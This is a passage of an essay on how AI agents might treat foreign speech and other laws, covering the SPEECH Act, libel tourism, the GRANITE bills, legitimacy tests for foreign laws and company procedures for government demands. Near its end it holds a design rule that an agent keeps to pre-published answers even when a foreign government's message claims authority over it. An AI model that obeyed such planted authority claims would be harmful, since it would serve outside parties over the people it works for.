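The winner must also show that the foreign court's claim to jurisdiction met American standards of due process. A writer can ask a court to declare the judgment unenforceable before the winner tries to collect, and can recover legal fees if the winner tries to enforce it and fails. Congress had considered a harsher bill that would have let writers sue foreign claimants for damages, but left that provision out of the law.

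The act also applies to judgments from friendly democracies. In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a judgment of about C$427,000 that a Canadian hotel and its owners had won in Nova Scotia against a Mississippi blogger. The blogger had not defended the Canadian case, and the hotel couldn't show that a Mississippi court would have found him liable.

This test is much broader than Cardozo's, because a mere difference in the protection of speech can be enough. If an agent used it, foreign speech laws would add almost nothing to the user's own law. Let H be what the user's own country forbids people to say and F what a foreign state forbids. The agent would follow the foreign ban only where the home country agrees with it, so it would refuse

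H ∪ (F ∩ H) = H

Comparing a foreign law with the law of the user's own country suits speech, because each country has usually decided deliberately how to balance free speech against other interests. It would work less well for other subjects, such as fraud. An agent that compared fraud laws in the same way could ignore another country's stronger protections for pensioners, even when it was taking those pensioners' money.

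It isn't clear how common libel tourism was. The Ministry of Justice's Libel Working Group did not find a significant number of claims involving foreigners among those filed in the High Court in 2009. But court records leave out disputes that end with a threat to sue. In 2007 Cambridge University Press agreed to destroy its unsold copies of *Alms for Jihad*, a book by two American scholars, after Bin Mahfouz complained. The low count is therefore weak evidence about how many writers gave in to threats, though it is good evidence that few foreigners sued in London.

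### Yahoo, Real Madrid and European refusals

American courts have been less decisive than the SPEECH Act suggests. In 2000 two French groups, including the anti-racism organization LICRA, complained that people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site. A Paris court ordered Yahoo to block French access to the memorabilia or pay 100,000 francs (about US$13,000) a day. Three experts had estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French users by IP address, and close to 90 percent if it also asked users where they were.

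Yahoo sued in California, and in 2001 a federal judge declared that the First Amendment prevented American courts from enforcing the order. An eleven-judge appeals panel dismissed the case in 2006. Three of the six judges who voted to dismiss thought California had no power over the French groups, and the other three thought the dispute wasn't ready for a decision. No majority ruled on whether the order was enforceable.

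By then Yahoo had banned most Nazi items from its auctions for users everywhere. It said the French order wasn't the reason, which is possible, since many Americans also objected to the auctions. Whatever the reason, Yahoo's legal right to keep the items up didn't help people who wanted to see them.

European courts also refuse each other's judgments, but only in extreme cases. In 2006 the French newspaper *Le Monde* linked Real Madrid to a doctor at the center of a cycling doping scandal. Spanish courts ordered the newspaper and its reporter to pay €300,000 to the club and €30,000 to a member of its medical staff. EU countries normally have to enforce each other's judgments, but an appeals court in Paris refused.

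In *Real Madrid v. Le Monde* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a French court must refuse to enforce a Spanish defamation judgment if enforcement would manifestly breach freedom of the press. The French judges could not reconsider whether the article was defamatory, but they could consider whether the damages were clearly out of proportion to the harm and to the resources of the newspaper and reporter. If so, they should refuse only the excessive part. This is a useful model for agents, since an agent can also obey part of a foreign demand. But the French judges could appeal to a common standard because France and Spain share a charter of rights and a court that interprets it, while Canada and the distant state have no such court.

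The EU goes further with lawsuits brought outside it. Its 2024 directive covers abusive lawsuits meant to silence journalists and campaigners, and member states had to put it into national law by May 2026. They must refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU if their own law would treat the lawsuit as unfounded or abusive. If a claimant based outside the EU brings such a lawsuit against someone who lives in the EU, that person can sue in their home courts for the costs and losses it caused. This is the kind of penalty that Congress left out in 2010, though it falls on private claimants and not on foreign governments.

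### The GRANITE bills

Several American legislators want to penalize foreign governments themselves. After Ofcom fined 4chan, the site's lawyer, Preston Byrne, published a draft law called the GRANITE Act ("Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion"). *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) describes the proposals' common design as a "shield" against foreign censorship orders in American courts, a "sword" that lets Americans sue the censor, and a set of definitions.

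Wyoming's House Bill 70 was the first version to reach a legislature. It defined a foreign censorship law as a law, order or formal demand that has restricting expression as its "primary purpose or a substantial effect", or that targets expression for its content, viewpoint or speaker. The US or Wyoming constitution also had to make it unenforceable. In *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*, Allaire (2026) thinks this definition could plausibly cover parts of the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The bill would have barred state courts from enforcing judgments based on protected speech, and state employees from helping foreign authorities pursue them. It would also have let people in Wyoming sue the foreign state for at least $1 million, or for the largest fine it had threatened if that was more.

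The bill had a serious gap, because a US state can't take away the federal immunity that protected Ofcom from 4chan's lawsuit. The bill deferred to federal law on this point, and according to Allaire, the committee's chairman reportedly couldn't explain what the bill would then accomplish. The House passed it anyway, by 46 votes to 12. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026) shows that a Senate committee recommended it 4–1 on 2 March 2026, but the Senate didn't take it up the next day. The session ended without a vote by the full Senate.

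| Proposal | Can people sue foreign states? | What a winner gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming House Bill 70 | Yes, as far as federal law allows | $1 million or the threatened fine, whichever is larger | Passed the House on 23 February 2026, then lapsed in the Senate |
| Wyoming draft for 2027 | No | A declaration or injunction, but no money | Working draft in committee |
| GRANITE Act in Congress (H.R. 10174 and S. 5478) | Yes | A declaration | Introduced in the House on 27 August and the Senate on 23 September 2026 |
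| HOMEFRONT Act in Congress (H.R. 10309) | Yes | $25,000, legal fees and an injunction | Introduced on 8 September 2026 |

A similar bill in West Virginia did not advance. In July 2026 ALEC, a group that writes model bills for state legislators, adopted a version with only the shield. *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act* (Byrne, 2026) reports that New Hampshire legislators filed their own bill for numbering on 1 September. The federal bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and the House GRANITE bill still had only one cosponsor on 18 November (Ji, 2026, *America Has 46 Days to Draw the Line Against Foreign Censorship*). Both House sponsors won re-election, so they can introduce the bills again.

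The federal bills could do what Wyoming can't, because Congress can amend the law on immunity. The GRANITE Act would let an American sue over a demand alone, even one that a regulator sent by email. The HOMEFRONT Act would allow a suit only when a foreign court has imposed the punishment, according to the Cato Institute's *The GRANITE Act*. If so, it might not cover a fine that Ofcom imposed without a court. The office of Congressman Warren Davidson, who sponsored the bill, describes the right to sue more broadly, as covering any American targeted by a foreign censorship law. The bill would also prevent extradition for protected speech.

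Some members of Congress want to personally penalize foreign officials who censor American speech. The Congress Docket's *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025* summarizes a bill that would bar these officials from the United States or deport them. A House committee sent the bill to the full House in April 2026.

The bills differ widely in how much they could cost a regulator. Ofcom sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses between February 2025 and April 2026. It can fine a small company up to £18 million, or about $25 million. If every notice led to a successful lawsuit, Ofcom would owe about $4.9 billion under Wyoming's original formula, but about $4.9 million if damages were $25,000 per lawsuit. Byrne says he wanted a deterrent strong enough to push foreign demands back into treaty channels, where American officials can review them.

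He justifies the bills partly by how companies responded to the 197 notices. He counts four public refusals, all by his own clients, and infers that the other 193 recipients apparently obeyed. That inference is shaky because some companies may have refused privately or ignored the notice, and others may have had no objection to answering. But the figures do fit what happened with libel, where threats seem to have mattered more than judgments.

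Byrne also argues that the federal definition of expression would cover the development of AI models. If so, an American developer could ask a court to declare that it need not pay a foreign fine for what its model wrote. But the bill regulates American courts, not developers' choices. Reason, quoted by Ji, observed that it "does not outlaw caving". A company could still build an agent that obeyed the foreign state's ban, and there would then be no foreign penalty for an American court to reject.

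### Whose public policy should an agent use?

A judge in New York applies New York's public policy because the state gave her that job. An AI agent that serves people in 150 countries doesn't belong to any one country's courts, so someone has to decide which country's public policy it applies. The main candidates are the developer's country, the deployer's and the user's.

Suppose a Canadian uses a German company's agent, built on an American model. He asks it to publish the cartoon, and later to print a leaflet promoting hatred of Jews, which he plans to hand out in Toronto. Canada punishes the willful promotion of hatred, and its Supreme Court upheld that law in 1990. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably protect the leaflet.

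| Whose public policy | The distant state's ban on the cartoon | Canada's law against the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's (United States) | The agent ignores it | The agent may ignore it too |
| Deployer's (Germany) | The agent probably ignores it, though Germany punishes some insults to religion | The agent obeys it |
| User's (Canada) | The agent ignores it | The agent obeys it |

Using the developer's public policy gives a bad result on Tuesday, because Canadian law is foreign to the developer and the agent can therefore disregard it even for a Canadian in Canada. A rule meant to protect Canadians from a distant legislature would instead replace their own legislature's decision with an American one.

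A developer could avoid this by never refusing the law of the user's own country on public-policy grounds. But American principles would still determine which other countries' laws count. The woman in France might lose her privacy rights over the photograph because of the First Amendment, which applies to neither her nor the Canadian writer.

The deployer's country has a better claim than the developer's, since the deployer deals with the user and a court in that country can hold the deployer responsible. But companies choose where to incorporate, so a deployer that disliked foreign consumer law could move to a country whose public policy opposed that law.

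The agent should by default apply the public policy of its user's country. The user acts there, its courts would probably hear any case against him, and he may have a vote on its laws. For most subjects, the agent should use Cardozo's narrow test, so that it doesn't reject every foreign law that differs from the law of the user's country. The developer would also need to set some limits of its own, because a government could declare that laws protecting foreigners from fraud offend its public policy.

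Even once the right country is identified, the test is hard to apply. Wyoming's draft for 2027 would require state employees to work out whether a foreign request concerns protected expression. In a comment on the draft, Wyoming Legislature's *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (2026), legislative staff warn that this may require complex constitutional analysis, which individual employees would find hard without guidance from courts or the attorney general. An agent faces the same problem many times a day. A country could help by publishing a list of the foreign laws its courts won't apply, much as the EU lists the American statutes its blocking regulation covers.

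### Exported values and counter-shields

Applying the public policy of the user's state answers much of the complaint that public-policy refusals export the values of whichever state hosts the developers. The complaint would be correct if agents applied the public policy of the developer's state, and Americans wouldn't always like the result. For example, if a newspaper in Nairobi built its agent on a Chinese model, the agent could ignore a Kenyan disclosure law because the law offended China's public policy.

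A shield that only protects people at home can still affect other countries. Byrne writes that the federal bill would not change what laws foreign countries can make. But Cato expects it may encourage some American companies to withdraw their staff and assets from countries that censor, and to keep serving users there until local internet providers block them. Britain would then have to choose between leaving its rules unenforced and blocking whole services, as Pakistan did with Wikipedia. That effect isn't neutral, though it may be a fair consequence of regulating companies that have no presence in the country.

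Broad shield laws can also lead other countries to pass their own. Cato concedes that other governments might retaliate by letting their citizens sue American officials, but replies that those lawsuits "would serve censorship rather than expression". Europe's directive is a counterexample, because Europeans claim to be using it to defend free speech against an American lawsuit. In February 2025 Amsterdam-based Greenpeace International cited the directive when it sued the American pipeline company Energy Transfer in a Dutch court over lawsuits the company had brought in the United States. The next month a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace organizations to pay more than $660 million, which the judge later cut by almost half. Energy Transfer asked an American court to stop the Dutch case.

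The wording of the GRANITE bills makes such conflicts more likely. Byrne thinks the federal definition would cover British public-order offenses and a proposed law on reporting court cases, as well as internet regulation. A state could define "foreign blasphemy laws" just as broadly, as any law that protects insults to religion, and let believers sue anyone who relied on one. An agent that obeyed the text of statutes would then face contradictory commands, like the German payment company.

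This is mostly an argument against penalties. If Canada and the distant state each refused to enforce the other's judgments, the cartoonist would be safe in Canada, the believers would have their ban at home, and neither government would have a new claim to bring to court. Agents could copy that arrangement without giving anyone a right to sue. The SPEECH Act has worked this way since 2010 without setting off a series of lawsuits between governments.

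### Why England changed its law

The pressure from libel tourism eased partly because England changed its own law. Section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013 prevents an English court from hearing a libel case against someone who lives abroad unless England is clearly the most appropriate of all the places where the statement was published. The government's notes to the act give the example of a statement published 100,000 times in Australia and 5,000 times in England, which would be a reason to sue in Australia. The rule did not initially cover defendants in the EU and a few neighboring countries, but Britain extended it to them after leaving the EU. Another section requires claimants to show serious harm to their reputation.

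Ehrenfeld would very likely have won on jurisdiction under section 9, because only 23 copies of her book reached England. But foreigners can still sue writers and publishers based in England. In 2021 the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich sued the British publisher of a book about Vladimir Putin's circle in London, and the parties settled.

American laws probably contributed to the change. In 2010 a House of Commons committee found it embarrassing that American legislators felt they had to protect their citizens from English judgments. But British writers had also suffered under the old law. The British Chiropractic Association sued the science writer Simon Singh over a newspaper column in 2008 and didn't drop the case until 2010. His case helped start a national campaign for reform, which all three main parties promised at the next election. It's hard to say how much the SPEECH Act would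 have achieved without this domestic pressure.

The distant state's own satirists suffer much more under its ban, but they can't easily campaign against it without going to prison. Other countries' refusals to apply the ban could still make its worldwide part useless, and the government could drop that part without allowing satire at home, just as England kept its libel law in force for English writers. But it would have little reason to drop it as long as claiming worldwide reach did it no harm.

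## Testing whether a state's law deserves recognition

A public-policy refusal depends on the values of one country, usually the user's. An agent could instead judge every foreign law by the same standard, whoever its user is, and follow only the laws that meet it. This would mean rejecting premise 1 of the critic's argument, that an agent obeys every applicable law. O'Keefe and colleagues don't defend that premise in full either. They think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

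There are four main kinds of legitimacy test, and a developer could write each as a short rule:

- Status test: Follow a law only if it comes from a government that the user's country recognizes.
- Process test: Follow a law only if its state scores above a fixed mark on a published index of democracy or the rule of law.
- Content test: Don't follow a law that violates a named list of human rights.
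- Authority test: Follow a law only if the state that made it has a claim to govern the people whose conduct it restricts.

### Recognized states and governments

A developer could apply the status test with a list. International lawyers usually define a state by the criteria of the 1933 Montevideo Convention: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. But governments decide for themselves which states to recognize, and they disagree. More than 100 countries recognize Kosovo, while Serbia, Russia and China don't.

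Recognition can also be a poor guide to who runs a country. In 2019 Britain recognized Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, as interim president, although Nicolás Maduro still controlled the army and the ministries. Each man appointed a board for the central bank, and both boards claimed authority over the bank's assets in London, according to the judgment in *Deutsche Bank v Venezuela*. In *Maduro Board v Guaidó Board* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that British courts had to accept the government's choice of Guaidó. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court allows appeal in part in Venezuela gold case* explains that under the one voice principle, courts treat the executive's statement on recognition as conclusive. Britain stopped recognizing Guaidó from 5 January 2023, but the Court of Appeal held that this did not affect his earlier appointments, Conventus Law reports.

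An agent that followed the one voice principle would leave diplomacy to the user's own government, which is an advantage. But an agent working for a British exporter in 2021 would have ignored any new consumer law from Maduro's government, even when selling to Venezuelans who lived under that law.

The International Court of Justice (1971) dealt with a similar problem in Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under an international mandate and stayed after the United Nations ended it. The court advised that South Africa's presence was illegal, and that UN members must not recognize it or have dealings that might entrench it. But the court made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because other countries could ignore these "only to the detriment of the inhabitants".

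An agent could copy this exception by following an unrecognized government's ordinary civil acts when ignoring them would only hurt the people who live there. For example, Canada doesn't recognize the Taliban government of Afghanistan, but if an Afghan woman in Toronto asked an agent to fill in a form that depended on her marriage certificate from Kabul, the agent should accept the certificate. It shouldn't follow the Taliban's 2024 ban on publishing images of living beings, since ignoring that ban takes nothing away from Afghans. The exception could also cover Taiwan, which only about a dozen states formally recognize, because its fraud laws protect 23 million people who would be worse off if an agent ignored them.

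However, the status test excludes very few laws. Nearly all states that punish blasphemy or insults to a ruler, including Pakistan and Thailand, are members of the United Nations.

### How the law was made

The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, scores 167 countries each year on a democracy index that runs from 0 to 10. It calls countries with more than 8 points full democracies, and those with more than 6 flawed democracies. Suppose an agent followed only the laws of full democracies. These are the scores of four countries near that cutoff:

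| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 8.28 | 7.92 | 8.22 | 7.98 | 7.83 |
| France | 7.99 | 7.99 | 8.07 | 8.07 | 7.99 |
| South Korea | 8.01 | 8.16 | 8.03 | 8.09 | 7.75 |
| Spain | 8.12 | 7.94 | 8.07 | 8.07 | 8.13 |

These countries' laws would have gained or lost recognition eight times in total over four years. The agent would have respected French privacy law for the woman in the photograph under the 2023 scores but ignored it under the 2024 scores, although France had not changed that law.

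A developer could reduce the flipping by dropping a country only when its score fell below 7.9 and restoring it only when its score rose above 8.1. If all four countries had started on the list, only Chile and South Korea would have been dropped, both in 2024. A lower cutoff would have the same problem with different countries. Romania, an EU member state, fell from 6.45 in 2023 to 5.99 in 2024, after its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. With a cutoff of 6, an agent would have stopped following Romania's fraud laws because of an election dispute.

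The result can also depend on which index is used. The Economist Intelligence Unit calls India a flawed democracy, while V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, has classed it as an electoral autocracy since its 2021 report. Rule-of-law indices measure something other than democracy, so they can rank states in a different order. In 2024 the World Justice Project ranked Singapore above the United States for the rule of law, but the United States scores much higher on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index.

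A country's score is also a poor guide to any particular law. Thailand scored 6.27 in 2024, so an agent using a cutoff of 6 would have recognized its law against insulting the monarchy. In the same year the index classed 60 countries, with about 39 percent of the world's population, as authoritarian. An agent that ignored all their laws would ignore their laws against fraud too, and could sell worthless investments to pensioners there.

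A better test would examine how the state made the particular law. A developer could require that an elected legislature passed it, that the state published it before enforcing it, and that an independent court can review it. Under this test, Thailand's law looks weaker, because a military junta raised the penalty to its present level in 1976. Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, banned Ahmadis from calling themselves Muslims by ordinance in 1984. But elected parliaments in both countries have since left these laws in place, and it isn't clear whether that makes up for how they were made. Checking the history of every statute would also take far more work than looking up a score.

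The philosopher John Rawls thought a legitimate government didn't have to be democratic. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office. He called it a "decent" people and thought liberal countries should treat it as an equal because it protects basic human rights, consults the different groups in its population, and has judges who sincerely believe its laws serve the common good.

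An agent that used Rawls's standard would accept laws from many more countries than an agent that required free elections, though there is no published list of decent peoples. But Rawls was deciding which countries liberal governments should leave in peace, not whose laws foreigners should obey. He also required a decent people to respect other societies' independence, including their religious and civil liberties, when seeking influence abroad. A state that threatens to imprison a Canadian for publishing a cartoon in Canada would have trouble meeting that condition, however well it treats its own people.

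### What the law requires

Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher and former justice minister, lost his professorship when the Nazis took power. In "Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law" (1946), he discussed the case of Puttfarken, a court clerk who had reported a merchant for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A Nazi court sentenced the merchant to death. After the war, a German court sentenced Puttfarken to life in prison for his part in the killing.

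Cases like this forced German judges to decide whether Nazi statutes had ever been valid. Radbruch thought courts should normally apply even an unjust statute, because people need to know what the law is, but he made two exceptions. A statute must give way when its conflict with justice becomes "intolerable", and it isn't law at all when its makers deliberately betrayed the principle that people are equal. German courts relied on the first exception again in the 1990s, when they convicted East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape.

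Radbruch's standard is deliberately hard to meet, so an agent that used it would still follow most bad laws. It would refuse to help with genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, as Kolt and colleagues say any well-aligned system must. Laws this extreme may be fairly easy for software to identify. In the Namibia case, South Africa offered evidence that apartheid promoted the inhabitants' welfare. The International Court of Justice found this evidence unnecessary because the laws were a matter of public record, and restricting people on grounds of race violated the UN Charter whatever the government intended.

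Kolt and colleagues are much less certain about ordinary injustice, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too few votes to change it. They suggest international human-rights law as one possible guide in such cases. A reader commenting on *Law-Following AI 3*, an early blog post by O'Keefe, made a similar suggestion. The reader pointed out that a law-following agent in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis, and proposed a common core of rights from treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

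Article 19 of that covenant protects freedom of expression, and its third paragraph sets out when a state may restrict it. An agent could apply the conditions to the ban on satire in three steps:

1. Provided by law: The restriction must be in a published law that is precise enough for people to know what it forbids. A ban on "offending religion" would probably be too vague, while a ban on drawing a named religious figure might be precise enough.
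2. Legitimate aim: The state must be protecting other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. A religion's reputation isn't on this list, so the distant state would have to rely on public order or morals. The UN's Human Rights Committee holds that restrictions based on morals must not come from a single tradition alone.
3. Necessary: The restriction must respond to a real threat, and the state must choose the least restrictive measure that would work. A long prison sentence for a cartoon is very hard to justify this way.

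The ban's worldwide reach makes the third step even harder to satisfy. If the distant state wants to prevent unrest among its own people, it can block the website at home, which restricts much less speech than forbidding the cartoon in Canada. The committee's general comment on blasphemy laws supports the same conclusion.

More than 170 states have joined the covenant, which makes it a better source of standards than a developer's own list. However, Saudi Arabia hasn't joined, and China signed it in 1998 but hasn't ratified it. These governments could fairly complain if an agent rejected their laws for breaking promises they never made. An agent can still use the covenant to decide what it will help with, but it can't claim that every state has agreed to be judged by it.

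The content test also doesn't limit where a law applies. In 1996 the Human Rights Committee decided that France had not violated Article 19 by convicting Robert Faurisson, a French academic, for denying that the Nazis used gas chambers to kill Jews. So a French ban on Holocaust denial may well pass the content test, although the committee has since taken a more critical view of laws about history. If France extended its ban to the whole world, an agent that applied only the content test would enforce it against an American in Ohio, even though the US Constitution protects what he wants to write.

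### Why a perfect democracy has no authority over outsiders

Denmark scored 9.28 on the democracy index in 2024, one of the highest scores in the world. If it extended its 2023 law against mistreating religious texts to everyone on Earth, a Canadian would have no obvious reason to obey it in Canada. Yet the law would come from a recognized state and an excellent democratic process, and its penalties are mild enough that it might also survive a human-rights test.

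A state's legitimacy at home doesn't establish its authority abroad. Democracy gives Danes a reason to accept Danish laws they dislike, because they had an equal say in making them and can campaign to change them. A Canadian affected by Danish law can't vote for or against any member of the Danish parliament, and no Danish politician will lose an election by ignoring him. Making Denmark more democratic wouldn't help him, since it would only give other people more power.

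The lack of a vote can't be the whole explanation, though, because tourists must obey the laws of countries where they can't vote. The tourist chose to go there and benefits from the local police and roads. A company that sells goods in Denmark has similarly chosen to deal with Danes, whereas the Canadian at home has neither visited the country nor done business there.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a more general account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his view, one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons he already has by following the first's instructions than by relying on his own judgment. For example, someone with no medical training has good reason to follow the government's drug safety rules, but an expert pharmacologist may not, because she knows more than the officials do. A government can therefore have authority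 over only some people, or only on some subjects.

Raz's account supports following some foreign laws. A Canadian who sells investments to pensioners in a small country already has a duty not to cheat them. That country's legislature probably knows better than he does which sales tactics mislead people there, so he will treat his customers more fairly if he follows its rules. It's much harder to argue that he has a reason to avoid satire, and that the distant state understands this reason better than he does.

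A believer could reply that everyone has a reason not to insult God, and that the distant state's scholars understand this reason very well. But Raz thought that on some subjects it matters more for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Religion is plausibly one of them. However, an agent applying this test would have to do moral philosophy on every task, to work out which subjects these are and what reasons each user really has.

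Democratic theorists have tried to find a simpler rule for deciding who should have a say. The "all affected" principle gives one to everyone whose interests a decision affects. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that applying this principle is circular, because who is affected depends on the decision, which depends on who votes. To avoid this circle, he included everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give practically everyone a vote on practically everything.

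An agent that recognized only laws that satisfy Goodin's principle would have to reject nearly every law in the world, including Canada's, because no country lets all foreigners vote. The distant state could also use the principle against Canada by arguing that Canadian law on satire affects believers abroad, who had no vote on it. The principle is more useful for explaining what is wrong with a worldwide ban, which affects people everywhere but has an electorate of only one country, than for deciding what an agent should do.

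The "all subjected" principle looks narrower, since it gives a say only to the people a state claims to rule or coerce. Arash Abizadeh applied it to immigration in "Democratic Theory and Border Coercion" (2008). A state uses guards and the threat of force against foreigners who want to enter, so he argued that it owes them a democratic justification for its border policy and can't settle that policy by asking only its own citizens. David Miller replied in 2010 that a border doesn't coerce people, because it only prevents them from doing one thing and leaves them many other choices.

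Miller's distinction could help the distant state, because its ban leaves the Canadian free to draw almost anything else. But the ban threatens the Canadian with prison for what he does in his own country, whereas a border keeps a foreigner out of someone else's. If the all-subjected principle covers any foreigner, it should cover him. Goodin later argued in "Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide" (2016) that this principle could also require a very wide electorate, since states claim to regulate so much conduct outside their borders.

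The distant state could satisfy the principle by giving Canadians a vote on its satire law or, more easily, by no longer applying the law to them. Once agents obey the ban, Canadians' lack of a vote becomes a practical grievance.

Consent is another possible source of authority. *Treaty-Following AI* relies on it for agents that states deploy, and consent could play a similar role for private users. If Canada agreed by treaty to apply another country's rules on exporting antiquities, Canadian users would have had a vote in choosing the government that accepted those rules.

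These arguments suggest a more definite rule for the authority test. An agent should follow a foreign law if the user is in that state, has chosen to deal with people there, is about to injure someone there, or lives in a country that has agreed by treaty to apply the law. This rule overlaps heavily with a connection threshold but gives a clearer answer for the refugee in Toronto. If the state he fled persecuted him and never let him vote, it seems to have no authority left over what he writes in Canada, even if he is still its citizen.

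### The cartoon under all four tests

The result depends partly on what kind of state passed the ban. The table compares a dictatorship that imprisons satirists with a full democracy that gives them small fines. Both claim to govern satire everywhere, and Canada recognizes both governments.

| Test | Dictatorship, prison sentences | Full democracy, small fines |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Passes | Passes |
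| Process | Fails | Passes |
| Content | Fails | Unclear, because the fine is mild but the aim is still doubtful |
| Authority | Fails for a Canadian in Canada | Fails for a Canadian in Canada |

Only the authority test protects the Canadian from both states, so a developer should apply it first and use the content test on the laws that remain. The agent would then dismiss most distant laws without judging another country's politics or morals.

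The order matters less to the teacher in the distant state who wants to draw the same cartoon for her neighbors. Her state has a claim to govern her, so she gets no help from the authority test, a territorial limit or a connection threshold. The content test does help her, because her agent can draw the cartoon if it follows Article 19.

Helping her is much more serious than helping the Canadian, because the agent would be breaking a state's law on that state's own territory. The government may block the agent, and the police may arrest her. A developer might have the agent refuse to make the drawing but tell her which law is responsible, or help only after warning her. The process test would be a bad way to protect her, because agents would stop recognizing all of a dictatorship's laws, including those against theft and murder. Even under a dictator, she is better off if other people's agents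 obey those laws.

### Objections to judging other countries' laws

One reason to limit agents by law rather than ethics is that developers don't have to choose the values. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) doubts that law avoids this choice, even without legitimacy tests. It criticizes proposals that treat law as a stable stand-in for a society's values, because legal systems conflict, and argues that an agent has to make value judgments once it follows the spirit of a law and not just the letter. Testing a law's content requires more of these judgments, because the agent has to evaluate whole laws as well as interpret them.

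Developers could run the tests quickly, but developers aren't elected. The user's government has a better claim to run them, and British courts already defer to their government on recognition, but a government might reject its rivals' laws and accept its allies'. The Human Rights Committee is more neutral, but it can't review the statutes of nearly 200 countries. It would probably work best for the user's government to set the rules and for developers to publish how they apply them. For agents that governments don't regulate, developers would have to set the rules as well as publish how they apply them.

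Critics could also call the tests imperialist. In the nineteenth century, Western governments judged Chinese, Japanese and Ottoman law to be below the "standard of civilization" and forced these countries to exempt Western residents from local courts. Britain and the United States kept this privilege in China until 1943. An agent would seem to be granting a very similar privilege if it ignored Chinese law for a foreigner in Shanghai because China scored badly on an index compiled in London.

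The comparison with Westerners in Shanghai fails as an objection to the authority test. They wanted to escape Chinese law in China, while the Canadian wants only to escape the distant state's law in Canada. The distant state is the one trying to govern people in another country. Under the authority test, China's law governs a Canadian in Shanghai, just as Canada's law governs a Chinese visitor in Vancouver, regardless of either country's democracy score.

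Applying the same rule to every country, including Denmark, should also make retaliation less likely, because governments would have less reason to resent it. A cutoff of 6 on the 2024 index, by contrast, would exclude 96 of the 167 countries. Their governments could respond by blocking the agents, or by requiring their own companies' agents to ignore Canadian law, in which case Canadians would lose protection against fraud by those companies' agents.

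Status and process tests would also give the most freedom to the states best able to overreach. Canada, where a court ordered Google to remove websites from its results worldwide, and Australia, where a regulator wanted a video hidden from everyone, are both full democracies. The United States scored 7.85 in 2024, so a cutoff of 6 would allow its secondary sanctions. An agent that trusted democracies too much would obey all of these demands but reject a dictatorship's food safety rules.

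Developers should worry most about the objection that agents would be choosing their own laws. Kolt and colleagues fear that this discretion could erode the rule of law, though they note that prosecutors who drop charges and judges who strike down statutes also decide which laws take effect. But prosecutors and judges answer to other officials, and a single model may make the same choice for millions of people.

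This objection is strong when the law is the user's own. Some self-described sovereign citizens insist that their government is illegitimate and that they owe it no taxes. If an agent would debate the legitimacy of Canadian tax law, such a user would have a good reason to keep arguing until it gave in. The agent should therefore start from Radbruch's position on the law of the place where the user is, and obey that law unless the injustice is extreme. A developer that also wanted to protect speech under Article 19 would need to write that exception in advance.

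The objection is weaker for a distant state's law. The rule of law requires a state to apply its laws equally to the people it governs, and the dispute is over whether the distant state governs the Canadian. Canadians have ignored foreign blasphemy laws for as long as Canada has existed, and this has not made Canada lawless. Kolt and colleagues also warn that systems that never resisted any law could create problems of their own.

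As with the balancing of interests, a developer can limit the agent's discretion by deciding the answers in advance and publishing them. The agent should keep to those answers even if a user makes a clever argument about legitimacy or a foreign government sends it a message claiming authority over everyone.

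## How companies decide which government demands to honor

Technology companies have received demands from foreign governments for more than twenty years, and many now follow a written procedure for deciding which ones to honor. Developers of AI agents could copy much of this procedure. But like Twitter's country-by-country withholding, it starts with a specific demand, and a law-deferring agent complies with the law without waiting for one.

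### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In April 2004 a Chinese journalist, Shi Tao, used his Yahoo account to email his notes on a Communist Party order to a pro-democracy website in New York. The order told the press how to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. Chinese investigators asked Yahoo's Chinese operation for information about the account, and it complied. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets, and he served more than eight.

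Yahoo said it had to obey Chinese law. At a hearing in November 2007, Congressman Tom Lantos told its executives that they were giants in technology and finance but morally "pygmies". The next year Yahoo, Google and Microsoft joined human rights groups, academics and investors in founding the Global Network Initiative. GFMD's *Global Network Initiative (GNI)* describes the initiative's purpose as helping companies respect free expression and privacy when governments want user data or the removal of content.

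Checking the paperwork would not have protected Shi, because the demand was in writing, came from a state security agency, and concerned a Chinese citizen acting in China. To protect him, Yahoo would have had to object to the law itself or decide earlier not to keep the data where China could demand it.

### From demand to decision

The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* commit member companies to a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

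1. Check the demand's form and authority: The company asks for a written demand that names the agency, the responsible official and the legal basis. If the law allows an oral demand, the company keeps a record of it.
2. Check local law: The company requires the government to follow its own legal process, and considers whether the law meets human-rights standards.
3. Read it narrowly: The company chooses the interpretation that restricts speech least, and takes a narrow view of the government's jurisdiction.
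4. Limit compliance by territory: The company can obey for users in that country and leave everyone else alone.
5. Challenge or escalate: If the demand looks overbroad or unlawful, the company can ask officials to change it, seek help from other governments or human rights bodies, or go to court.
6. Notify the user: The company says what it has blocked, why, and on whose authority.
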